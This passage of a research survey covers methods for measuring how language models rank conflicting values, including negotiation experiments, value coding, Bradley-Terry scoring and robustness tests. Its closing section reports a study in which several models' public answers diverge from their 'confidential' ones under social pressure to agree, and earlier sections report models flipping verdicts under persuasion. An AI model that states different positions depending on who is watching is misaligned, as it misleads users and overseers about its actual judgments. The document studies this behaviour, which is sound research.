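| Weights of the colleague's agent | Opening asks for 4 | Opening asks for 1 |
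|---|---|---|
| Favour honesty | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Favour the promise | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Changing the opening moves the deal by 1.4 steps under either set of weights, while changing the weights moves it by only 0.4 steps under either opening. If the honesty-weighted agents had happened to face only high openings and the others only low ones, the researcher would have seen a gap of 1.8 steps and attributed all of it to the weights.

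Scripting the other side's opening is better than scripting the agent's own, because an agent's first offer may express its priorities. An agent that cares more about honesty might well open by offering more disclosure. Researchers should record these first offers as separate evidence and use the scripted runs to measure how much of the later bargaining merely follows from the opening offers.

Researchers can't swap a model's own priorities in this way, since nobody assigned them, but they can use the assigned weights as a calibration. If the deals follow those weights, the researchers can remove the weights, keep both openings, and offer the pairs of packages again. An exchange rate that stays between two and three under both openings is then some evidence of a priority. If the deals don't follow the assigned weights, there is little reason to trust them as a guide to the model's own priorities.

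### Training models to settle conflicts

In *Learning to Negotiate*, two copies of Qwen3-14B with opposed personas discuss 1,100 invented dilemmas for up to seven turns each. The researchers train one copy and freeze the other. A judge model scores the final plan from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation that ends without agreement scores zero.

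During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge model compared plans from the trained and original models and preferred the trained model's handling of the conflict in 63% of the comparisons it decided consistently. These figures measure how well a model settles disputes. They don't show which value it would favour, because the personas supplied the values and each agent's prompt included an instruction to consider the other's aims.

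One dilemma resembles the job-cuts case. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent must honour confidentiality and the other must pursue justice. The trained model proposed guiding the client to confess to the authorities, and the original model proposed a voluntary disclosure through a legal intermediary. Both plans are meant to serve both values by having the client act, but neither covers what the therapist should do if the client refuses. A researcher would have to add the refusal to the scenario to see how the models would handle it.

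The training may also make later concessions harder to interpret. A model trained with a score of zero for every failed negotiation has learned to reach agreement, and it may give up a value it favours just to get one. The researchers warn that faster agreement could mean premature compromise.

### Assigned interests, skill and leaning

A deal may favour the promise because the experimenter gave that side a stronger position, because its agent bargained better, or because the models themselves lean towards promises. Models differ widely in bargaining skill. Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate a job offer with several terms, each against a copy of itself, and measured the two sides' combined gain. GPT-5 scored 0.960 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754, compared with 0.874 for pairs of business students. Adding a planning module that tracked the other side's interests, without changing the model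 itself, raised Gemini's score to 0.860 but barely changed GPT-5's.

Skill also affects who gets the gains. When GPT-5 negotiated a property's price with students, it took 60.3% of the gains on average. Weak arithmetic can distort an exchange rate. GPT-5.2 made no calculation errors in *PieArena*, while GPT-4.1 calculated correctly only 5.4% of the time. If a model like GPT-4.1 gives up two steps of disclosure for one of confidentiality, it may have misjudged what the package was worth.

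Having the models swap sides separates skill from leaning. Let *y* be the percentage of the gains that goes to the honesty side. When model A speaks for honesty and B for the promise, and when they swap,

$$y_{AB} = s + k + a + b, \qquad y_{BA} = s - k + a + b$$

Here *s* is the split that the assigned interests would produce between equally skilled agents with no leaning, *k* is A's advantage in skill, and *a* and *b* are A's and B's leanings towards honesty. The leanings keep their signs after the swap because a model that leans towards honesty bargains harder when arguing for it and concedes sooner when arguing against it. Half the difference between the two results is *k*, and their average is *s* + *a* + *b*. A negotiating with itself gives *s* + 2*a*, and B gives *s* + 2*b*, so the average for the mixed pair should lie halfway between these two results.

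Liang and Xu's data can be used to check this arithmetic, with the buyer's share in place of the honesty side's. When each model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer's share was 37.9% for GPT-5.2, 53.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91.4% for Qwen3-Max.

| Pair | First model buys | Second model buys | Average | Halfway between self-play results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 45.9% |
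| Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 61.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 64.7% |

The predictions are within three points of the actual averages. The skill gaps are also consistent with each other. Gemini leads GPT-5.2 by about 5.7 points and GPT-5.2 leads Qwen by 3.7, which predicts that Gemini would lead Qwen by 9.3. The actual lead is 8.9. Qwen3-Max therefore tilts strongly towards buyers, whichever side it is on, and is the weakest bargainer of the three. A researcher could detect the tilt, but not the weak bargaining, from its negotiations with itself alone.

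A tilt towards the honesty side could be an accidental habit, like a tilt towards buyers, rather than a moral priority. The average also still contains *s*. Controlling for both problems requires a neutral version of the negotiation, which keeps the same points for each package but replaces disclosure and confidentiality with, say, delivery dates and colours. If the honesty side averages 55% in the original and the matching side averages 50% in the neutral version, the five-percentage-point difference comes from the content. That difference might still reflect skill at arguing about honesty, which is also a problem with assigned debates.

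Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips, with each player's private values for the chips drawn at random. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and language models 62%. But GPT-4o made more cautious proposals than people did, leaving more of the gains to the other players. GPT-4o presumably has no moral views about the chips, so similar generosity in the job-cuts case would be weak evidence that it cares little about what it gives up. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and later models may concede less.

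The best candidate for a leaning shared by many models is a tendency towards equal division. In Liang and Xu's game, an impatient buyer should in theory get about 13% of the gains and a patient one about 91%, but all nine models produced less extreme splits. This could reflect a preference for fairness or a failure to work out how strong the patient side's position is. Limited ability alone is unlikely to explain it, because impatient buyers still received 46.1% when the three companies' best models negotiated with one another. Appeals to fairness in the agents' messages aren't reliable evidence of a preference for it, because the agents sometimes made them while their private reasoning was self-interested.

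### Who the other party is

An agent may also concede more to some partners than to others. *CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh, 2026) compares the value preferences of 24 models from eight families across reciprocal, coopetitive (both cooperative and competitive) and altruistic cooperation. Its 1,778 scenarios cover all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values, or about 40 per pair if evenly spread.

In the job-cuts case, the employee might be someone who has shared confidential news with the colleague before, a rival for the one post that will survive, or a stranger to whom the colleague owes nothing. The disclosure and confidentiality terms could be identical in all three versions. If an agent insists on confidentiality only when the employee is a rival, it may be protecting the colleague's job and not the promise. Cooperative scenarios provide evidence about concessions only where the agents can exchange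 one term for another. If each agent only picks an option, the result ranks the values but doesn't show how much of one an agent would give up for another.

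## Turning transcripts into a ranking of values

To get a ranking of values from a debate or negotiation transcript, a researcher usually labels the values in each message, then converts the model's choices between those values into scores. An error in either step can be mistaken for a property of the model.

### Labelling the values in a message

Value coding means labeling a piece of text with values from a fixed list. For the Reddit debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen took their list from *Values in the Wild*, a taxonomy of more than 3,000 values that Huang and colleagues found in real conversations between users and Claude models. Its second level groups these into 276 broader values. The two researchers and three language models each classified the 276 as moral, epistemic, aesthetic or instrumental, and the researchers kept the 110 that at least four of the five considered moral. After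 trial runs on 100 disputes, they dropped or merged values that overlapped or rarely came up, which left 48.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigned up to five of the 48 values to each message. It was told to pick the values the writer used to decide who was at fault. In the job-cuts case, a message in favour of telling might get "honest communication" and "respect and dignity". A message in favour of silence might get "privacy and confidentiality" and "trust creation and maintenance", because the list has no label for promise-keeping. Since the list was drawn from Claude's conversations, it may also lack labels for values that other models express more often than Claude does.

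To compare two sets of labels, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the sets share by the number of different labels in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of five share three values, they contain seven different values, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. With four shared values, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

Gemini's labels had an average similarity of 0.53 with a human coder's, 0.55 with GPT-5's and 0.53 with Kimi K2.5's. When Gemini coded the same messages a second time, the similarity between its two sets of labels was only 0.64. If every set had five labels, 0.64 would mean that about one label in five changed between runs, and 0.53 would mean that Gemini and the human disagreed on about three in ten. The only human coder was one of the researchers, who coded 100 messages, so the figures don't measure how well two people would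 agree.

Two codings of the same message had a similarity of 0.53, which is too little agreement for conclusions about single messages. The labels for Claude's and GPT-4.1's messages were almost as similar, at 0.48, when the two models gave the same verdict. If "honest communication" appears among the labels for Claude's message about the job cuts but not for GPT-4.1's, a second coding could easily remove the difference.

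Averages over thousands of messages are more reliable because random errors largely cancel out, but systematic errors remain. A judge that labels every refusal with personal autonomy will overcount that value however many debates it labels. Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated their analysis of value similarity with GPT-5's labels and found the same patterns, so the patterns are probably not due to a quirk of Gemini's, although both judges could share a bias.

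### The values in the Reddit debates

GPT-4.1 appealed to personal autonomy, honest communication, and consent and personal boundaries more often than its opponents did. Claude and Gemini emphasized empathetic dialogue more. Claude, for example, more often brought up constructive dialogue, reconciliation and handling emotions.

These differences may come partly from the verdicts. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster far more often than the other two models, and a message that clears someone for refusing a request will naturally mention boundaries. Comparing only messages with the same verdict would show whether GPT-4.1 still appeals to autonomy more often.

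The researchers also measured whether models that began by disagreeing came to cite the same values. The table gives the average similarity in the first and last rounds of the simultaneous debates.

| Pair | Reached consensus | Did not reach consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

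Similarity rose by 30–60% in debates that reached consensus, compared with 6–17% in the others. The models may have agreed because their values converged, or they may have agreed first and then cited the usual reasons for the verdict they now shared. The final similarity scores fit the second explanation, since they are close to those of any two models that give the same verdict (0.42 to 0.48). To tell which happened, a researcher would have to check whether a model's values start to shift in the rounds before it changes its verdict.

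The same doubt applies to what Sachdeva and van Nuenen call inherited values. A model inherits a value if it changes its verdict and then cites a value that only its opponent cited in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 most often inherited empathy and understanding. The researchers treat inherited values as a sign of which values were most convincing, but a model may cite them only to explain its new verdict.

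### Why mentioning a value is not ranking it

A model can mention a value and then override it, as in "Honesty matters, but she gave her word." A coder who counts labels would record one point each for honesty and promise-keeping, even though the model put the promise first.

One of the Reddit experiments shows that a model can mention a value much more often with little change in how its debates go. When the models were instructed to emphasise empathy and understanding, GPT-4.1 cited this value in 49% of its messages in debates with Claude, up from 26%, and in 48% in debates with Gemini, up from 24%. The length of the debates and the rate at which models changed their verdicts stayed much the same. The debates therefore showed little sign that empathy had become far more important to GPT-4.1, although a count of mentions would suggest that it had.

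Scoring endorsement separately solves part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' judge model gave each response two scores for a value. The first, from 1 to 6, measured how closely the response fitted the value, and the second, from −2 to +2, measured whether it criticised or defended the value. The sentence about the colleague's word would get a low or negative endorsement score for honesty and a positive one for keeping the promise. Correlations among two judge models and three student annotators ranged from 0.74 to 0.80, and the main judge agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another.

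*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) splits the task differently. A language model first breaks a text into short statements that each express an attitude. A second model, trained for this, decides whether a statement is relevant to a value and, if so, whether it supports or opposes that value. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, so a statement that supports honesty with probability 0.90 and opposes it with probability 0.05 scores 0.85. A statement that isn't relevant to the value gets no score, so silence about a value isn't counted as indifference to it.

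The trained model was right about relevance for 90% of test items and about support or opposition for 91.5%. A coder who always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on the second measure, since 146 of the 200 items supported their value, so the 91.5% is less impressive than it looks. The test items were also short, self-contained statements, which are easier to code than a debate message that concedes a point before rejecting it.

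Even perfectly accurate endorsement scores would not produce a ranking, because a message can strongly endorse both honesty and promise-keeping. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) ranks values by telling models to present arguments for their most preferred values first and recording where each value first appears. Without that instruction, the order of arguments could reflect style, since many writers save their best argument for last. The verdict is better evidence, because choosing "tell" means breaking at least part of the promise, whatever the model wrote about both values.

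### When the coder confuses neighbouring values

Researchers who rely on labels also need to know which values the coder mixes up. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model named the value a text expressed most clearly, followed by two alternatives. The 20 models analysed put the right value first 68.3% of the time and among the top three 89.2% of the time. Individual human annotators matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, and two annotators chose the same label for only 62.4% of the texts, so some of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

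About half of the models' errors (50.9%) replaced a value with its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, twice the rate that the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce. Many of these errors also ran mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Label the models gave | Share of texts | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
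| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

When most models mislabeled a text expressing universalism, they usually read its concern for everyone as care for particular people. With conformity, they tended to label the safety a rule provides instead of respect for the rule.

Labelling errors that favour one value can create a ranking where none exists. Suppose a model defends universalism in 100 messages and benevolence in another 100. The models in this study recognised universalism 47.5% of the time and benevolence 81.8% of the time. Because some messages about each value are mistaken for the other, a typical model labelling these messages would count about 50 for universalism and 111 for benevolence. The debater would seem to favour benevolence by more than two to one, and running more debates would make this false result look more certain.

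The errors also vary between coders. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, labelled 85.9% of all texts correctly. Larger models may do better still, as may models given definitions of the values, since the prompt in this study listed only their names. But the texts were unusually clear because the researchers had kept only those that two other models labelled identically, so real debate messages are probably harder to label. This is a concern for work such as Li and colleagues' comparison of human and AI debates, which used a language model to assign Schwartz's values to the arguments.

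A researcher can reduce the effect of a coder's errors by testing it on texts with known labels and correcting the counts for the errors it usually makes. A safer method is to label the two sides of each conflict before any model sees it, then record only which side the model chose. The transcript can help explain the choice, but the ranking no longer depends on how a coder interpreted it.

### From choices to scores

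Once each side of a conflict has a label, every verdict is a win for one value and a loss for another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes this procedure for the dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues wrote. When a model picks an action, all the values behind that action win and all the values behind the rejected action lose. One verdict can therefore produce several wins that are not independent, so a researcher who treats them as separate observations will be overconfident in the ranking. *RobotValues* (2026), which tests models on conflicts a household robot might face, excludes pairs in which both actions serve the same category of value. With Schwartz's ten values, this rule would exclude the job-cuts case, where both sides count as benevolence.

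The Bradley-Terry model turns these results into one score per value. If honesty has the score θ_H and promise-keeping has θ_P, the model gives this probability that honesty wins:

$$P(H \text{ beats } P) = \frac{e^{\theta_H}}{e^{\theta_H} + e^{\theta_P}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_H - \theta_P)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so researchers usually fix the average score at zero. To find the difference from a win rate, they take the logarithm of the odds. If honesty wins 73% of its conflicts with promise-keeping, the difference is

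$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

A win rate of 50% means a difference of 0, and 88% means a difference of about 2. The Elo ratings in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues use the same formula, scaled so that a difference of 1 equals about 174 points.

With more than two values, a program finds the scores that make all the observed results most probable. These scores also predict the results of conflicts that nobody has measured. If honesty is one point above promise-keeping and promise-keeping is one point above kindness, the model should choose honesty over kindness 88% of the time. If it does so in only 55% of those conflicts, one score per value does not describe the model's choices, even though honesty still ranks first.

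A score also needs a margin of error. If honesty wins 73 of 100 independent conflicts with another value, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. Running one story 100 times can give a similar interval, but it applies only to that story. Values with close scores can also change places when a few results change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes, and it is easy to check a ranking of values in the same way.

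### What a single score hides

The Bradley-Terry model always ranks the values or ties them, even when the choices are inconsistent with any ranking. Suppose a language model's preferences form a cycle: it favours honesty over promise-keeping, promise-keeping over kindness, and kindness over honesty, each time in 60% of conflicts. Every value wins 60% of the time against one rival and 40% against the other, so the three scores come out equal. A researcher who saw only the scores would think the language model was indifferent, although it has a preference in every pair.

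The researcher can detect the cycle by comparing the predicted and observed win rates. Equal scores predict a 50% win rate for each pair. If one score per value were enough, three 60% results that form a cycle would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, given 100 independent conflicts per pair. Some statistical models can represent cycles directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model captures cycles poorly and describes an alternative that gives each item several numbers instead of one.

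A cycle doesn't have to mean that the model is confused. It can arise because the researcher pooled settings in which the model has different but perfectly orderly priorities, as in this example:

| Setting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Honesty | Promise-keeping | Kindness |
| Family | Promise-keeping | Kindness | Honesty |
| Friends | Kindness | Honesty | Promise-keeping |

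If a third of the stories come from each setting, honesty beats promise-keeping, promise-keeping beats kindness, and kindness beats honesty, each in two thirds of the stories. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet described the same paradox in elections.

The mix of stories can also determine which value comes first. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for cases where choices depend on a context that the fitted model doesn't include. If every pair is equally common, the scores rank items by their average chance of winning, known as the Borda count. With half of the stories about work and a quarter about each of the other settings, honesty would win 62.5% of its conflicts on average, promise-keeping 50% and kindness 37.5%, which is the same order as in the work stories alone.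 If half were about family instead, the ranking would match the order in the family stories. If a model's priorities depend on context, an overall ranking may therefore reflect the researcher's mix of stories as much as the model.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this kind of structure in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. One task was to decide which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, and another was to decide which of two cities has the larger population. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, and tested a condition that any model with one score per item has to meet. If A beats B and B beats C at least half of the time, then

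$$p_{AC} \geq \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

In nearly all combinations of model and task, violations of a single ordering were larger than random noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so pooling different prompts does not explain them.

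Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, in which each choice follows one of up to five orderings, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. The mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ordering did. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, and it favored children and pregnant women. Human answers fell into about three groups. The largest (59%) had priorities similar to Gemma 4's, while another (26%) favored doctors and executives over children.

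A model can produce multiple orderings because its knowledge is unstable. Several models needed more than one ordering to compare city populations, where values play no part. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Unstable knowledge may also explain some moral choices, although the researchers interpret the orderings in the moral task as competing sets of values inside one model. DeepSeek's estimate for the car dilemmas, 4.89 orderings, was also close to the maximum of five the researchers allowed, and their method was less reliable with that many.

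### Whether there is an ordering to find

The best-known evidence for a single ordering comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers presented 23 language models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which outcome it would prefer. The researchers then swapped the order of the options and combined the answers into a probability for each pair.

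They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows the model's evaluation of some outcomes to be less steady than of others:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test fitted this description better and had fewer cycles. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports part of this conclusion, since it found that a single ranking also fitted the forced choices of seven newer models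 well.

A low rate of cycles is easier to achieve when the outcomes vary widely. Three outcomes picked at random will then often be far apart in appeal, and even a fairly erratic chooser would rarely produce a cycle among them. Outcomes that are close in appeal are a harder test.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed such a test in *Incoherent Values?*, using what they call value ladders. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one property. The ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes" runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement. The researchers then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never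 make the model less likely to choose it.

The win rates met this condition in 59.5% of comparisons on average across 16 model configurations. *Incoherent Values?*, the MINT lab's summary, gives an example in which the fixed alternative was saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5-Hybrid became less likely to choose the human's happiness at two of the steps where that happiness increased, including the last. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They did not apply this ranking consistently when they compared each version with something else.

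Letting a model reason before answering generally helped:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GLM-4.5-Hybrid was the exception. Size had no consistent effect, as the medium-sized GPT-5.4-Mini did better than both the smaller and larger versions. This is weak evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim about scale, because it rests mainly on three sizes from one family, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

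The test behind the 59.5% average is also too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. A model fails if any of its seven win rates drops even slightly from the one before. For example, a model that picks the happiness over the alligator in 90% of trials at one step and 80% at the next fails, even though it prefers the happiness both times and there is no cycle. But a model that ignores the improvements and always picks the alligator passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration, so part of its score may come from choices that the improvements didn't affect. Across all configurations, 77% of comparisons showed such a trend, so the models usually responded to the improvements in the right direction.

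The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they tested different kinds of choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models' choices among very different outcomes mostly fit one overall ranking. Ajayi and colleagues found that the ranking often doesn't hold when outcomes differ by small steps. A model could therefore reliably put honesty far above tradition and still have no fixed order between honesty and promise-keeping. This is a reason to report groups of values with similar scores instead of a strict order.

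Both studies used forced choices with no opponent, no arguments and no chance to compromise, so neither shows whether a model's ordering of values would survive an exchange with another model. A researcher could test this with the versions of the job-cuts case that gradually raise the stakes for the employee. Two models would judge each version independently, then debate it and judge it again. If a model's independent verdicts move steadily from staying silent to telling the employee as the potential loss grows, but its verdicts after the debate go back and forth, the debate has disturbed an existing ordering. If the independent verdicts already go back and forth, the model had no clear ordering for the debate to reveal.

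## Testing whether the priorities hold when the setting changes

A ranking of values is more useful if it holds outside the scenarios that produced it. Researchers can test this in six steps, from asking the same question again to giving the model a different job. Each step changes more than the one before, so a ranking that still holds in the later steps is better evidence of a stable ordering.

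| Test | Change to the job-cuts case | What a new verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | None | Noise |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in other words | Noise, unless one wording always has the same effect |
| New opponent | A different model argues for silence | Response to the arguments, or conformity |
| New audience | The manager will read the reply | Dependence on who is listening |
| New role | The model answers as the manager | Obedience to the role, or a different ranking in it |
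| New deployment | The model writes a staff handbook instead of giving advice | A different ranking for a different task |

If a model's verdict changes in the same direction each time a setting is used, the verdict depends systematically on context. Changes that have no consistent direction and average out over many runs are noise. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) separates the two by repeating some questions after three to four weeks. A model is sensitive to framing if it repeats its choices on identical prompts but not on reframed ones. If its choices change even on identical prompts, it is erratic.

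Many studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes, and this figure mixes noise with real shifts. Suppose a model answers "tell" with probability *p* in one setting and *q* in another. The flip rate between settings exceeds the average flip rate within them by only the square of the difference:

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{between settings}} - \underbrace{\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{average within settings}} = (p-q)^2$$

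If the model answers "tell" in 80% of runs when it replies privately and 50% when the manager reads the reply, a run from one setting will disagree with a run from the other 50% of the time. Two runs from the same setting would disagree 41% of the time on average, so the 30-point shift raises the disagreement rate by only nine points. Comparing the two percentages of "tell" answers directly is more sensitive and also shows the direction of the change.

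### Reruns, rewording and instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who ran the Reddit debates, also tested how easily single models change their verdicts on such disputes. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 2,939 posts in up to 11 ways. Four other models judged the originals three times and each rewritten version once. On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the original posts and changed the instructions.

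| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not all alike) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Small edits, such as a remark on the weather | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| A remark that supports or blames the narrator | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Different point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
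| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions, only the post | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits falls largely within the noise, but their comparison makes the models look more stable than they are. The first row counts a post if any of three runs differs, while the other content rows compare one new verdict with the most common of the three. With two possible verdicts, a single new run would differ from the most common verdict only a third to two thirds as often as three runs would disagree with each other. For GPT-4.1, that rate would be roughly 1–3%, so small edits probably have a modest effect of their own. DeepSeek's figures show the mismatch most clearly, since a remark about the weather is very unlikely to make a model more consistent.

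Models blamed one party less often, and blamed both or neither more often, when the posts were rewritten without the forum's jargon and in neutral first person or in third person. The shift was systematic, but the instructions also changed to suit the new format, so the narration may not account for all of it.

The effects of the instructions appear even larger, but the last three rows come from 100 posts that the researchers chose to include equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full collection, over half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and models rarely changed those, so the smaller sample has a higher proportion of verdicts that change easily. Comparisons within a row are safer, and they show that moving the same instructions to another message affected GPT-4.1 far more than Claude.

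With no instructions, the models mostly gave supportive advice. The share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% of answers reached no verdict. Some of the apparent flips are coding errors, because another model sorted the advice into verdicts, and two people who tried this agreed on only 66% of answers. The direction is still clear, because across all the changes of instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, with a flip rate of 19.4%.

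Flips were most common on posts where a model's verdict already varied between reruns. We would expect this from a stable ordering if the values in those posts were nearly tied, because a small influence would then be enough to change the verdict. But the flips favoured the narrator by more than four to one, and random influences would not produce that imbalance.

### An opponent who keeps arguing

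A model may repeat its verdict reliably but abandon it at the first objection. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on the 1,613 everyday conflicts from *What's the most important value?*. Each model answered every question ten times. In a separate test, a second copy of the model argued for the rejected option for up to nine rounds.

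Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of cases after one round of persuasion. Random variation can't explain this, because its choice had varied across ten runs on only 29% of the questions. But the model may have had few preferences to begin with, because it tended to pick whichever option came second. When the researchers reversed the order, it chose the same action less than half of the time. Mistral-7B changed its choice least often under persuasion, and its choice had varied across runs on fewer than 1% of the questions.

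Even Mistral's consistency depended on the format. When the models wrote freely instead of picking an option, Mistral took the same stance in all ten answers on only 58% of the conflicts. GLM4-9B, which had never varied in its forced choices, was consistent on 48%. Part of the drop came from answers that restated the question without taking a side. Researchers therefore can't assume that a priority found with multiple-choice questions will appear in a debate, where models write freely. They also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to tell how firm its choice is, since Du and colleagues found that it had little relation to stability.

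Using a copy of the same model as the persuader keeps the two sides equal in ability, but it tests the model against only one opponent. A full test would use several opponents and keep the speaking order fixed, because how readily GPT-4.1 yielded in the Reddit debates depended on whether it had already answered. It would also report each direction separately. If the persuader moves the model from "tell" to "stay silent" in 30% of debates and from "stay silent" to "tell" in 60%, the model probably favours honesty, but an overall rate of 45% would hide this preference.

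### Public and confidential answers

Changing the audience can alter what a model writes even if nobody offers a new argument. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss for five rounds whether to promote someone, endorse a political bill or submit a manuscript. The copies had roles that gave them reasons to disagree, but the prompts did not tell them to persuade each other or reach agreement.

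At each turn, a participant gave a public answer, which the other participant read, and an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential. Each answer named one of the two decisions. Only the public answers entered the conversation, so both responded to the same history and only their stated audience differed. The participant also filled in a short survey under each condition.

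The researchers then varied the first participant's background. Some backgrounds supported the position its role suggested. Others made it socially useful to agree with the second participant, either because of something in their past, such as an obligation to a sponsor, or because the first participant would depend on the second in future. They ran each combination of ten models, three decisions and five backgrounds five times, for a total of 750 runs.

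Without any added background, the public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8% of the first participant's turns. The figure was 0.5% when the background supported the role and 39.9% when it made agreement useful. For the second participant, who was under no such pressure, it was 0.6% in those same debates. Longer prompts and long conversations therefore can't explain the increase. The average also hides large differences between models:

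| Model | No added background | Agreement useful because of the past | Agreement useful for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
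| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

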